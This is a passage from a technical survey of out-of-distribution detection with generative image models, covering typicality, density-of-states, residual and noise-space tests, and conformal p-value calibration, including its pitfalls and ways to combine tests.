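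Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) evaluated typicality on single images with Glow models in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.064 with the plain likelihood to 0.870 with typicality. Typicality checks both tails, which is a disadvantage when OOD inputs have low likelihoods. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.848.

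### OOD inputs with ordinary likelihoods

The PixelCNN in the table never detected NotMNIST because the letters and the clothing had almost identical log-likelihood histograms. Larger batches don't help in such a case, because as a batch grows, the statistic approaches the difference between the average log-likelihoods of the OOD and clean data, which is zero if the averages agree. Nalisnick and colleagues also compared a maximum mean discrepancy test whose features were gradients with respect to the pixels. It flagged every batch of ten NotMNIST images, with a 5% false positive rate. The model therefore contained information about the difference that was missing from the likelihood value.

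Glow trained on CelebA had the same problem with CIFAR-10. The average log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was even closer to the training average than that of new CelebA images, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR-10 images and pass the new CelebA images. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes.

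Simple image edits can also move OOD inputs into the clean range. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN images, which lowered their likelihoods under a CIFAR-10 model to about the level of CIFAR-10's. For batches of five, the typicality test's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.335. It was below 0.5 because the likelihoods of the altered SVHN images were closer to the average CIFAR-10 likelihood than those of CIFAR-10 images were. Changing the contrast requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

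Morningstar and colleagues attribute the CelebA failure to how a flow's log-likelihood adds two terms, the log-density of the noise vector and the log-determinant. An OOD image can have unusual values of both that add up to an ordinary total. For example, suppose clean images have terms near −1,000 and 4,000. An image with terms of −1,500 and 4,500 has the same log-likelihood, 3,000, so the typicality test doesn't flag it.

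Density-of-states estimation (DoSE) measures how common an image's values of several statistics are among clean images. For a flow, it fits smoothed histograms to the training data's values of the two log-likelihood terms and their sum. It then adds the logarithms of the three estimated densities for a new image and classifies the image as OOD if the total is low. For Glow trained on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, DoSE reached an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.634 for typicality. Modeling the three statistics jointly instead of with separate histograms raised the AUROC to 0.949.

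Researchers still use both methods. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, a 2026 benchmark on brain recordings, includes them but fits them to held-out clean data instead of training data. In image experiments, Bomatter and colleagues found that this change made little difference. *LACToS* (2026) applies typicality to small regions of an image to locate the anomalous part.

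The diffusion-model test by Barkley is a version of the same idea. Its statistic divides the size of the log-density's gradient with respect to the image by the log-density's curvature. For a standard Gaussian, this ratio is ‖x‖²/D, which is close to 1 on the shell. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the ratio need not be 1 for other distributions, but in practice it is consistent across clean inputs and different for OOD inputs.

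### Correlated residuals

Wang and colleagues give an example of an OOD input that a typicality test can't detect even when the model is a standard Gaussian. Its coordinates alternate between two numbers whose squares add up to 2, such as 1.2 and about 0.75. The average squared coordinate is exactly 1, so the vector lies on the shell of radius √D, but a standard Gaussian would practically never produce such a regular pattern.

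They therefore test for correlations instead of length. A residual is the actual pixel value minus an autoregressive model's prediction, divided by the standard deviation of the error. If the predictions are correct, the residuals of a clean image are white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. This requires the model to predict the average value of each pixel correctly, but not the whole distribution.

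The Box–Pierce statistic, from the analysis of time series, adds up squared correlations:

$$Q = D\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Here ρ̂_l is the correlation between residuals l positions apart. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, each lag adds about 1 to Q on average. Wang and colleagues use only lags that connect pixels in the same column, up to a limit of 1,200 positions, which leaves 12 lags for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. If the correlation at one of them is 0.2, that lag adds 3,072 × 0.04 ≈ 123 to Q, compared with an expected total of 12 for independent residuals. The test classifies an input as OOD when Q is large.

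The table compares this white-noise test with a two-sided likelihood test, which is the typicality test with the median log-likelihood of clean data in place of the entropy estimate. The linear model is a multivariate Gaussian fitted directly to the pixels. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All values are AUROCs for single images.

| Trained on | OOD data | Autoregressive network, two-sided likelihood | Autoregressive network, white noise | Linear model, two-sided likelihood | Linear model, white noise |
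|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The linear model's success is surprising because the model can't represent an animal or a vehicle. Its success suggests that these image collections differ mainly in simple correlations between pixels. The linear model also reproduced the original likelihood failure, so that failure isn't specific to neural networks. When low likelihood counted as OOD, the linear model's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.02.

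To reduce such low-level differences, Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. The white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.58 with the autoregressive network and 0.60 with the linear model. Applying the linear model to the reconstruction errors of a VAE raised the AUROC to 0.84. On synthetic images with smaller differences in content, no test was consistently best.

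### The noise vector as a sample

Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, describe a case in which the likelihood contains no information. If clean data are uniform between 0 and 1, every sequence of values in that range has the same likelihood, so the typicality statistic is always zero. It is zero even for a hundred new values that all lie below 0.1, which clearly don't fit the uniform distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the mismatch because it compares the distribution of the sample with the uniform distribution.

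Such tests are hard to extend to data with many dimensions, but a flow can avoid this problem. If the flow fits perfectly, the 3,072 coordinates of a clean image's noise vector are independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution. Bomatter and colleagues test whether the coordinates look like such a sample.

Earlier tests of the noise vector used only its length. *WAIC, but Why?* proposed flagging vectors far from the shell of radius √D. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, for a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a version of this test missed every batch of MNIST digits, while a typicality test detected every batch of ten images. Zhang and colleagues then showed that a noise vector's length carries little information about the image. They rescaled the noise vectors of OOD images to lie exactly on the shell and used the flow to map them back to images, which looked similar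 to the originals.

Zhang and colleagues also split each noise vector into shorter vectors and treated these as a sample. Their statistic measures how far the sample's mean and covariance are from those of a standard Gaussian. For batches of five house-number images with doubled contrast, the AUROC was 1.000. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it was only about 0.7, even with batches of 200.

Bomatter and colleagues test single images with two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the coordinates with the standard normal distribution. Sort the coordinates from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍D₎, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Then

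$$S_{AD} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

*Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) describes the Anderson–Darling test as a refinement of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that gives more weight to the tails. It detects a wrong mean, a wrong variance or a distorted shape in the distribution of the noise vector's coordinates. Suppose half of 3,072 coordinates equal 1 and the other half equal −1. The vector's length is √3,072, which is typical of standard normal noise, so a test of length passes it. But the Anderson–Darling statistic, S_AD, is about 550. For standard normal noise, S_AD averages 1 and exceeds 2.5 only 5% of the time.

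Because S_AD uses sorted values, it can't detect patterns in the order of the coordinates. For these, Bomatter and colleagues use the power spectrum, which measures how much of the vector's variation occurs at each frequency. They divide the standard deviation of the spectrum's values by their mean:

$$S_{CV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{spectrum}}}{\mu_{\text{spectrum}}}$$

For independent Gaussian noise, the spectrum's values follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so S_CV is about 1. A regular pattern raises S_CV by concentrating variation at a few frequencies. For example, if one wave accounts for 5% of the total variation in 3,072 coordinates, S_CV is about 2.2. Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change S_CV, but it does change the variance, which S_AD detects. Bomatter and colleagues convert both statistics to quantiles on clean data and use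 the larger one as the OOD score.

Unlike the score test, this test does not use an alternative parameter θ̃. It detects deviations from two properties of Gaussian noise, and its power depends on whether OOD images disturb those properties.

The result depends on the particular flow as well as on the distribution it represents. Applying the same rotation to every noise vector leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so adding a rotation to a flow does not change the likelihood it assigns to any image. But the rotation changes the individual coordinates and therefore both statistics. The test probably benefits from the way image networks preserve spatial structure. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, images with high spectrum statistics had visible checkerboard-like patterns in their noise.

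### Results with flow matching

Bomatter and colleagues compared the noise-space test with the plain likelihood, typicality and DoSE on their three flow-matching models. They shrank the CelebA photographs to 32 by 32 pixels instead of enlarging the smaller images, because enlarging an image blurs it and makes detection trivial. In an earlier study that they cite, this change lowered another method's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.999 to 0.502.

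| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

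The noise-space test had the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs and was very close to the highest on the sixth. DoSE had a much smaller advantage over typicality than in the 2020 experiments with Glow. Both did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, because CelebA's likelihoods fall in the middle of CIFAR-10's broader range. The noise-space test had an AUROC of 0.671 on this pair, which is still too low for reliable detection.

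The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 on either side of these values, but they account only for the choice of test images. Each collection has only one model, so the intervals don't measure how much retraining would change the results. The 0.144 lead over DoSE on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is only moderately larger than the 0.105 difference Bergamin and colleagues found between two checkpoints of the same Glow run.

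Bomatter and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for the noise-space test. For JPEG compression, the noise-space test scored 0.97, compared with 0.44 for typicality and 0.65 for DoSE. Its lowest score was 0.60, for contrast changes, where typicality scored 0.69. For added Gaussian noise, it scored 0.91, while the other three methods scored 1.00. The Anderson–Darling statistic was more sensitive to brightness changes, and the spectrum statistic was more sensitive to motion blur and coarse pixels.

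Large areas of constant colour cause a different problem because the flow often fails to turn them into ordinary noise. Flat patches remain visible in the noise vector, which makes the Anderson–Darling statistic large. This happens with clean CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net architecture is the cause. Calibration keeps the overall false positive rate at the chosen level, but clean photographs with plain backgrounds are wrongly flagged more often than other clean photographs. Typicality and DoSE also give their highest OOD scores mostly to simple clean images, whereas the highest noise-space scores go mostly to house numbers.

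## When a p-value is valid

The score, layer-norm, typicality and noise-space methods each turn an image into a number. The classical way to get a p-value from that number is to look it up in a chi-squared table, which needs no further data. The alternative is to rank it among the numbers from a calibration set of held-out inputs. The table fails for single images and neural networks. Ranking works with any model, as long as the held-out inputs are comparable with new clean ones.

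### The chi-squared table

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, under the null hypothesis, the likelihood ratio statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per tested parameter as the number of test inputs grows. The score, Wald and gradient statistics have the same limit. The score is a sum with one term per input, so by the central limit theorem it becomes approximately Gaussian, with the Fisher information as its covariance matrix. All four statistics then approach the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector, which has a chi-squared distribution.

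This argument has several conditions, and testing one image with a neural network breaks them:

- There must be many test inputs. A single image contributes one term to the score, so the central limit theorem has nothing to average.
- The number of parameters must stay fixed while inputs accumulate. The Glow model of Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.
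- The parameters must be identifiable. Otherwise the Fisher information has no inverse.
- The model must be correct. Otherwise the Fisher information is not the true covariance matrix of the score.
- The likelihood must have its maximum inside the parameter space, close to θ0. Refitting the brightness model to one photograph instead drives the variance to zero, at the edge of the space.

The score statistic doesn't use the refitted parameters, so the last condition matters less for it, but it still needs the others. For the Glow model, the chi-squared distribution would have 44 million degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of about 9,400, or 0.02% of its mean. If we ignored the other conditions and used this distribution to compute p-values, a clean image whose statistic was just 0.1% above the mean would get a p-value of about one in a million. The spread would be this narrow only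 if the 44 million derivatives were nearly independent, but the network computes all of them from the same 3,072 input values.

### One observation from an exponential distribution

The table can be badly wrong even when the model is correct and has one identifiable parameter. Let the family contain the exponential densities λe^(−λx) for x ≥ 0, which often describe waiting times. The null hypothesis is λ = 1, and a single observation x = 5 arrives. Its log-likelihood is

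$$\ell(\lambda) = \log\lambda - 5\lambda$$

The maximum is at λ̂ = 1/5, where ℓ is −2.61, compared with −5 at λ = 1. The slope at λ = 1 is 1 − 5 = −4. The Fisher information is 1/λ², which is 1 at the null value and 25 at λ̂. The four statistics are therefore:

- S_LR = 2(−2.61 + 5) = 4.78
- S_W = 25 × (−0.8)² = 16
- S_S = (−4)²/1 = 16
- S_G = (−4) × (−0.8) = 3.2

Under the null hypothesis, an observation exceeds x with probability e^(−x), which gives the exact p-values. The score statistic is (x − 1)². Since x can't be negative, the statistic reaches its observed value of 16 only when x is at least 5, which has probability e^(−5) = 0.0067. The other two statistics reach their observed values when x is at least 5 and also when x is small (below 0.035 for the likelihood ratio statistic and below 0.2 for the gradient statistic), so their exact p-values are larger. The last two columns of the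 table give the true false positive rates of tests that take their thresholds from the chi-squared distribution.

| Statistic | Value at x = 5 | Table p-value | Exact p-value | True rate at nominal 5% | True rate at nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4.78 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 6.8% | 0.18% |
| Score | 16 | 0.00006 | 0.0067 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Wald | 16 | 0.00006 | 0.0067 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
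| Gradient | 3.2 | 0.074 | 0.188 | 16.5% | 7.5% |

All four p-values in the table are too small, and the score statistic's is too small by a factor of more than 100. The score test is nearly right at the 5% level, so a check at that level alone would miss the problem. At the 0.1% level, which an operator screening thousands of images might prefer, it flags 14 times too many clean inputs. With 100 observations instead of one, its false positive rate at that level is about 0.14%, so the approximation works in the large-sample setting that Wilks had in mind.

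More inputs don't help if the model is wrong. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) simulates a particle physics search in which the test compares the number of unusual events with the number that a background model predicts. When the prediction was 10% too low, a nominal 5% test flagged roughly one in four samples of pure background. A test that ranked the same counts among counts from real background samples still flagged only 5%.

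### Ranking the new input among clean ones

Suppose the operator has n calibration inputs with statistics T₁, …, Tₙ, and the new input has statistic T. The rank-based p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T\}}{n+1}$$

For example, if 4 of 99 clean photographs have a statistic at least as large as the new photograph's, then p = 5/100 = 0.05. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value, after conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and others developed to give error guarantees for any model.

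The p-value is valid if the calibration inputs and a new clean input are exchangeable, so that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. To prove this, call the new statistic Tₙ₊₁ and let Rᵢ be the number of the n + 1 values that are at least as large as Tᵢ, counting Tᵢ itself. Then p = Rₙ₊₁/(n + 1). Let k be (n + 1)α rounded down. At most k of the values can have Rᵢ ≤ k, because the smallest value in that group has the whole group at or above it. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so

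$$P(p \le \alpha) = P(R_{n+1} \le k) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof uses no property of the fitted model, the statistic or the data distribution, and it holds for every n. In the exponential example, about 7 of 999 calibration values would be 16 or more on average, which gives a p-value near 0.008, close to the exact 0.0067. The p-value would still be valid if the clean data weren't exponential, and even an untrained network gives valid p-values. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) stresses that the quality of the detector affects only its power.

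*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used an early rank-based p-value from a deep generative model to detect images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the training images and applied the formula above, treating low likelihood as evidence against the null. Changes of about 3% of the pixel range were enough to lower the likelihood systematically. Like Bishop's threshold, this test would miss images of house numbers.

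### Why the formula adds one

Bergamin and colleagues leave out the ones added to the numerator and denominator and estimate the tail probability as the plain share of calibration values at or above the new value. This estimate is exactly zero when the new value is larger than all n calibration values, even though a new clean input has a 1 in n + 1 chance of having the largest value.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, analyse the same mistake in genetics. Under the null hypothesis, the number of calibration values at or above the new one is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. A test that flags an input when the plain share is at most α therefore has a false positive rate of

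$$\frac{\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor + 1}{n+1}$$

where ⌊nα⌋ is nα rounded down. This rate never falls below 1/(n + 1), however small the tester makes α. With 3,000 calibration images, the number that Bergamin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the rate at α = 0.01 is 1.03%, so the error is negligible. At α = 0.0001 it is 0.033%, more than three times the nominal level.

P-values of zero are a bigger problem when an operator tests many inputs. With 1,000 calibration images, about 30 of 30,000 clean images would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests could prevent these false alarms, because zero is below any threshold.

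### Calibrating on the training data

A model usually fits its training images better than new ones. If the training images also serve as the calibration set, a new clean image looks more unusual than it should. In the extreme case, a model that memorizes its training set gives every training image a higher likelihood than any new image. A low-likelihood test then gives every new clean image the smallest possible p-value and flags them all.

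Song and colleagues ranked new images among the training images, so the exchangeability proof doesn't cover their test. The p-values of clean test images were still almost uniform, as they should be, which suggests that their PixelCNN had overfitted very little. A model trained for longer or on a smaller dataset could give a different result. Bergamin and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their calibration images from the official test split and evaluating on the rest.

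The proof requires the statistic to be fixed before calibration, so less obvious kinds of reuse also break it. If an operator tries several stopping points or sets of layers and keeps the one that gives the calibration images the smallest statistics, those images are no longer exchangeable with new images. With a downloaded model, the operator may not know which images it was trained on.

Keeping calibration data separate leaves less data for training. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a compromise, cross-conformal calibration, which divides the clean data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each on nine of the parts. Every clean input then gets a statistic from a model that was not trained on it. The guarantees for such methods are weaker than those for a single clean split, and training a large generative model ten times may be infeasible.

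### Calibration data from another time or source

Splitting one collection at random guarantees that the calibration and test images are exchangeable, but a deployed system's inputs are not randomized in this way. If the calibration photographs were taken in summer and the new ones in winter, the data-source null may be false for every new photograph, including those the operator would consider clean.

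Araz and Spannowsky simulated a modest shift in which the scale of clean test scores differed by 25% from that of the calibration scores. The false positive rate of a nominal 5% test rose to about 10%. On a public benchmark of simulated particle collisions, a similar mismatch produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations when there was no signal.

Such failures are at least easy to detect if the operator has some recent clean inputs. The p-values of these inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a pile-up near zero means that the calibration set is out of date. Bergamin and colleagues checked this for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, and the p-values of clean images looked uniform for both the typicality and score statistics. This was expected, because their calibration and test images came from the same split.

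If the shift only changes how common each kind of clean input is, weights can correct for it. Suppose a quarter of the calibration photographs but half of the new ones were taken at night. Each night photograph then gets weight 0.5/0.25 = 2 and each day photograph 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. With w(x) as the weight of input x, the weighted p-value of the new input x̃ is

$$p_w = \frac{w(\tilde x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i \ge T\}}{w(\tilde x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

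where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With the correct weights, this brought the false positive rate in the simulation by Araz and Spannowsky back to about 4.5%. In practice the weights have to come from the new inputs themselves, which may include OOD inputs. If many house numbers arrive, an estimate of what has become common will give inputs like them large weights, and the correction may hide what the test is supposed to find. Araz and Spannowsky warn of the corresponding problem in physics, where learned weights can absorb part of a real signal.

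### Separate calibration for each group

A p-value can be valid overall but wrong for every kind of input. Araz and Spannowsky simulated clean data from six groups with increasing scores and calibrated them together. The combined false positive rate was correct, but the average p-value fell from 0.66 in the first group to 0.33 in the last, when it should have been about 0.5 in each. Bomatter and colleagues' noise-space test has this kind of problem, since it flags clean photographs with plain backgrounds more often than other clean photographs.

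The remedy is to rank each new input only among calibration inputs from its own group, which is called Mondrian calibration. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) does this for a flow trained on the showers that photons leave in a particle detector. It divides the showers into five bins by energy and computes rank-based p-values separately in each. If the showers within each bin are exchangeable, the false positive rate in every bin is at most α. The operator has to choose the groups in advance, because the guarantee fails if they are drawn around inputs that look suspicious.

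Each group also needs enough calibration inputs of its own, because the smallest possible p-value with m calibration inputs is 1/(m + 1). A test at the 0.1% level therefore needs at least 999 per group. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed groups with a measure of similarity. This can catch, for example, a number of bicycle rentals that would be normal at 8:00 but is strange at another hour. Focusing on similar inputs leaves less data to learn from, so the method also uses the unlabelled test inputs. A final ranking step keeps the p-values valid under exchangeability.

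### Outliers in the calibration set

Large calibration sets usually contain some outliers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration images are outliers and that their statistics are larger than those of all clean images. A test at the 1% level flags a new image only if at most nine calibration statistics are at least as large as its own. It therefore never flags a clean image, and the false positive rate is zero. The test also loses power, because it flags an OOD image only if the image's statistic is larger than that of at least one of the ten outliers.

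Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. If the calibration set has n₀ clean inputs and n₁ outliers, a new clean input satisfies

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1 - \alpha - F)$$

where F is the expected share of the outliers whose statistics are at or below the test's threshold. When outliers tend to have large statistics, F is less than 1 − α and the test is conservative, meaning that its false positive rate is below α. Bashari and colleagues observed this on nine real datasets. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced a nominal 5% rate to about 0.9%.

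The effect can reverse when the statistic is the raw likelihood. Suppose the test treats low likelihood as evidence that an image is out of distribution, and 50 of 1,000 calibration images are house numbers. Their likelihoods are so high that F is close to 1, and the bound on the false positive rate at the 5% level becomes 5.3%. Since F can't exceed 1, contamination never adds more than αn₁/(n₀ + 1) to the false positive rate, so the loss of power is normally the more serious problem. Outliers in the training data don't affect validity if the calibration set is clean, because the proof holds for any fixed statistic.

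Deleting the most suspicious calibration inputs to regain power also removes clean inputs. If all 1,000 calibration images are clean and the operator deletes the ten with the largest statistics, the false positive rate of a 1% test rises to 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the inputs with the largest statistics, perhaps 50 of them, and delete only the confirmed outliers. This gave considerably more power in their experiments, especially at low levels of α. Some outliers remain, and the guarantee is only approximate.

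### Dependent inputs and ties

Hennhöfer and colleagues list dependence in time and in space as common reasons why exchangeability fails. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and measurements from neighbouring places tend to be similar. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 frames, 100 from each of ten clips, and the statistic barely varies within a clip. A frame from a new clean clip has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all 1,000, because there are effectively only eleven values to compare, one per clip. Its p-value is then 1/1,001, so a test at the 1% level flags clean clips about 9% of the time. Using one frame from each clip restores validity, but the smallest possible p-value is then 1/11.

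Ties cause less trouble. The formula counts a calibration value equal to the new one as evidence for the null hypothesis, which can only make the p-value larger. Choi and colleagues' ROSE score, for example, is zero for every image whose layers all have below-average statistics, and all these images get a p-value of 1. If the conservatism matters, the tester can break ties at random. Let A be the number of calibration values above the new one, E the number equal to it and U a random number between 0 and 1. Then

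$$p = \frac{A + (E+1)\,U}{n+1}$$

is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show that the details matter, since some plausible variants of this formula are not valid. One variant reuses the random numbers within a group of tied inputs and gives the smallest ones to the inputs with the largest scores, which can raise the false positive rate even for a single input.

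### Bootstrapped batches

For a batch of M inputs, the calibration values should also come from batches. Nalisnick and colleagues draw theirs with replacement from 5,000 clean images. These bootstrapped batches share images with each other but not with the new batch, so the new batch is not exchangeable with them. The bootstrapped averages also scatter around the calibration set's average, which differs from the true average by chance, and their spread doesn't account for that difference.

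The effect depends on the batch size. Consider a test that flags a batch when its average log-likelihood is outside the middle 95% of the bootstrapped averages. If the calibration set has N images and the batch has M, the variance of the difference between a clean batch's average and the calibration average is 1 + M/N times the bootstrap estimate. With N = 5,000 and M = 25, the false positive rate is 5.1%, which is harmless. It rises to about 7% for batches of 1,000 and 17% for batches of 5,000.

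Nalisnick and colleagues mostly tested much smaller batches, but they set each threshold from only 50 bootstrapped batches, which causes a larger error. Even if those 50 batches were independent, a new clean batch would have a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding their largest value. A threshold no higher than that value would therefore have an average false positive rate of at least 1 in 51, or about 2%, instead of the intended 1%.

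Splitting the calibration set into separate batches avoids both problems, because separate batches of independent images are exchangeable with a new clean batch. But 5,000 images make only 200 batches of 25, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201.

### The calibration set in hand

The guarantee P(p ≤ α) ≤ α is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. An operator normally uses one calibration set for a long time. If that set contains too few unusual clean images, the threshold will be too low and the false positive rate too high for as long as the set is in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how far the rate can differ from α.

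With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the test flags an input when fewer than ten calibration values are at least as large, so its threshold is the tenth-largest calibration value. The false positive rate is the share of all clean inputs above that threshold. For a statistic with a continuous distribution, this share behaves like the tenth-smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore follows a beta distribution, which in general is

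$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

Here the distribution is Beta(10, 991), with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.003. About 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%. The table shows, for α = 0.01, how the spread shrinks with more calibration inputs.

| Calibration inputs | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation | Chance of a rate above 1.5% |
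|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0018 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | below 0.01% |

The spread relative to α is roughly 1/√(nα), so lower levels need more data. At α = 0.001, an operator would need about 10,000 calibration inputs to match the relative precision of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.01.

Operators who want a guarantee that holds for more than the average calibration set can use the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues. The adjustment replaces each p-value with a larger one, so that for at least 90% of calibration sets (or any other chosen share) the false positive rate is at most α at every level α at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. To be flagged at the 1% level, an input then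 has to rank in the top 4 of the 1,001 instead of the top 10. An operator who commits in advance to using only the 1% level can flag the top 6 with the same 90% confidence.

Because all new inputs share one calibration set, their p-values are also slightly correlated, which matters when an operator tests many inputs at once.

### Too few calibration inputs

With 50 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a test at the 1% level can never flag anything. The random formula for ties removes this limit. Without ties it becomes p = (A + U)/51, and an input above all 50 calibration values gets a p-value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1/51. The 1% test therefore flags it with probability 51%, however extreme it is.

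The random step keeps the false positive rate at exactly 1%, but it makes the decision nearly random. Deng and Fu prove that it keeps single-input p-values valid and show that it can yield detections where the ordinary formula allows none. They conclude that randomization generally can't replace a larger calibration set, since it adds no information about the tail of the clean distribution.

Another option is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration values and read p-values from its tail, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but they depend on the curve's shape beyond the largest clean value, and the exchangeability guarantee no longer applies. Resampling keeps more of the guarantee. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection from little data, trains its candidate detectors on repeated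 random resamples of the clean data and calibrates without holding out a separate part. This is practical for small detectors on tabular data, but for a PixelCNN or a flow, collecting more clean images is usually easier than retraining the model many times.

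## Combining several tests on one input

Ranking a new image among clean ones gives a valid p-value for each statistic, so one image can have several p-values. For example, the typicality test might give 0.10 and the score test 0.02. An operator working at the 5% level needs a rule that combines these into one p-value to decide whether to flag the image. Flagging it whenever any test does would cause too many false alarms, since two independent 5% tests together flag 9.75% of clean images, and five flag 23%.

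### Sources that only one test detects

Bergamin and colleagues justify combining the score and typicality tests with two examples. Both use the Gaussian with D independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and a model family in which only the mean vector can vary. For n inputs, the statistics are

$$S_S = \frac{1}{n}\left\|\tilde x_1+\dots+\tilde x_n\right\|^2, \qquad T = \left|\frac{\|\tilde x_1\|^2+\dots+\|\tilde x_n\|^2}{2n} - \frac{D}{2}\right|$$

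Let D = 100, and suppose an OOD source always produces the all-zero vector. The score statistic of this vector is 0, the smallest possible value, so its p-value is 1 and the score test never detects the source. The typicality statistic is 50, whereas clean inputs exceed 14 only about 5% of the time. The p-value for 50 is about 0.00000001, so the typicality test always detects the source.

The other source draws each coordinate from the same Gaussian but keeps only positive values. Squaring removes the sign, so the squared length of such an input has the same distribution as that of a clean input. The typicality test therefore flags this source only at its false positive rate, however many inputs arrive. But each coordinate has a mean of about 0.80 instead of 0. When we add two clean inputs, many of their coordinates partly cancel, while those of two positive inputs never do. The score statistic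 therefore averages 164 for a pair from this source, compared with 100 for a clean pair, and a 5% score test detects about 99% of these pairs.

This example works only with at least two inputs. With one, both statistics depend only on the input's squared length, so neither test can detect the positive source. The case for combining the tests on single images therefore depends on neural networks, whose gradients can contain information that the likelihood does not.

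### Fisher's method and two alternatives

Bergamin and colleagues combine the p-values with a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1925. For k p-values, the statistic is

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j$$

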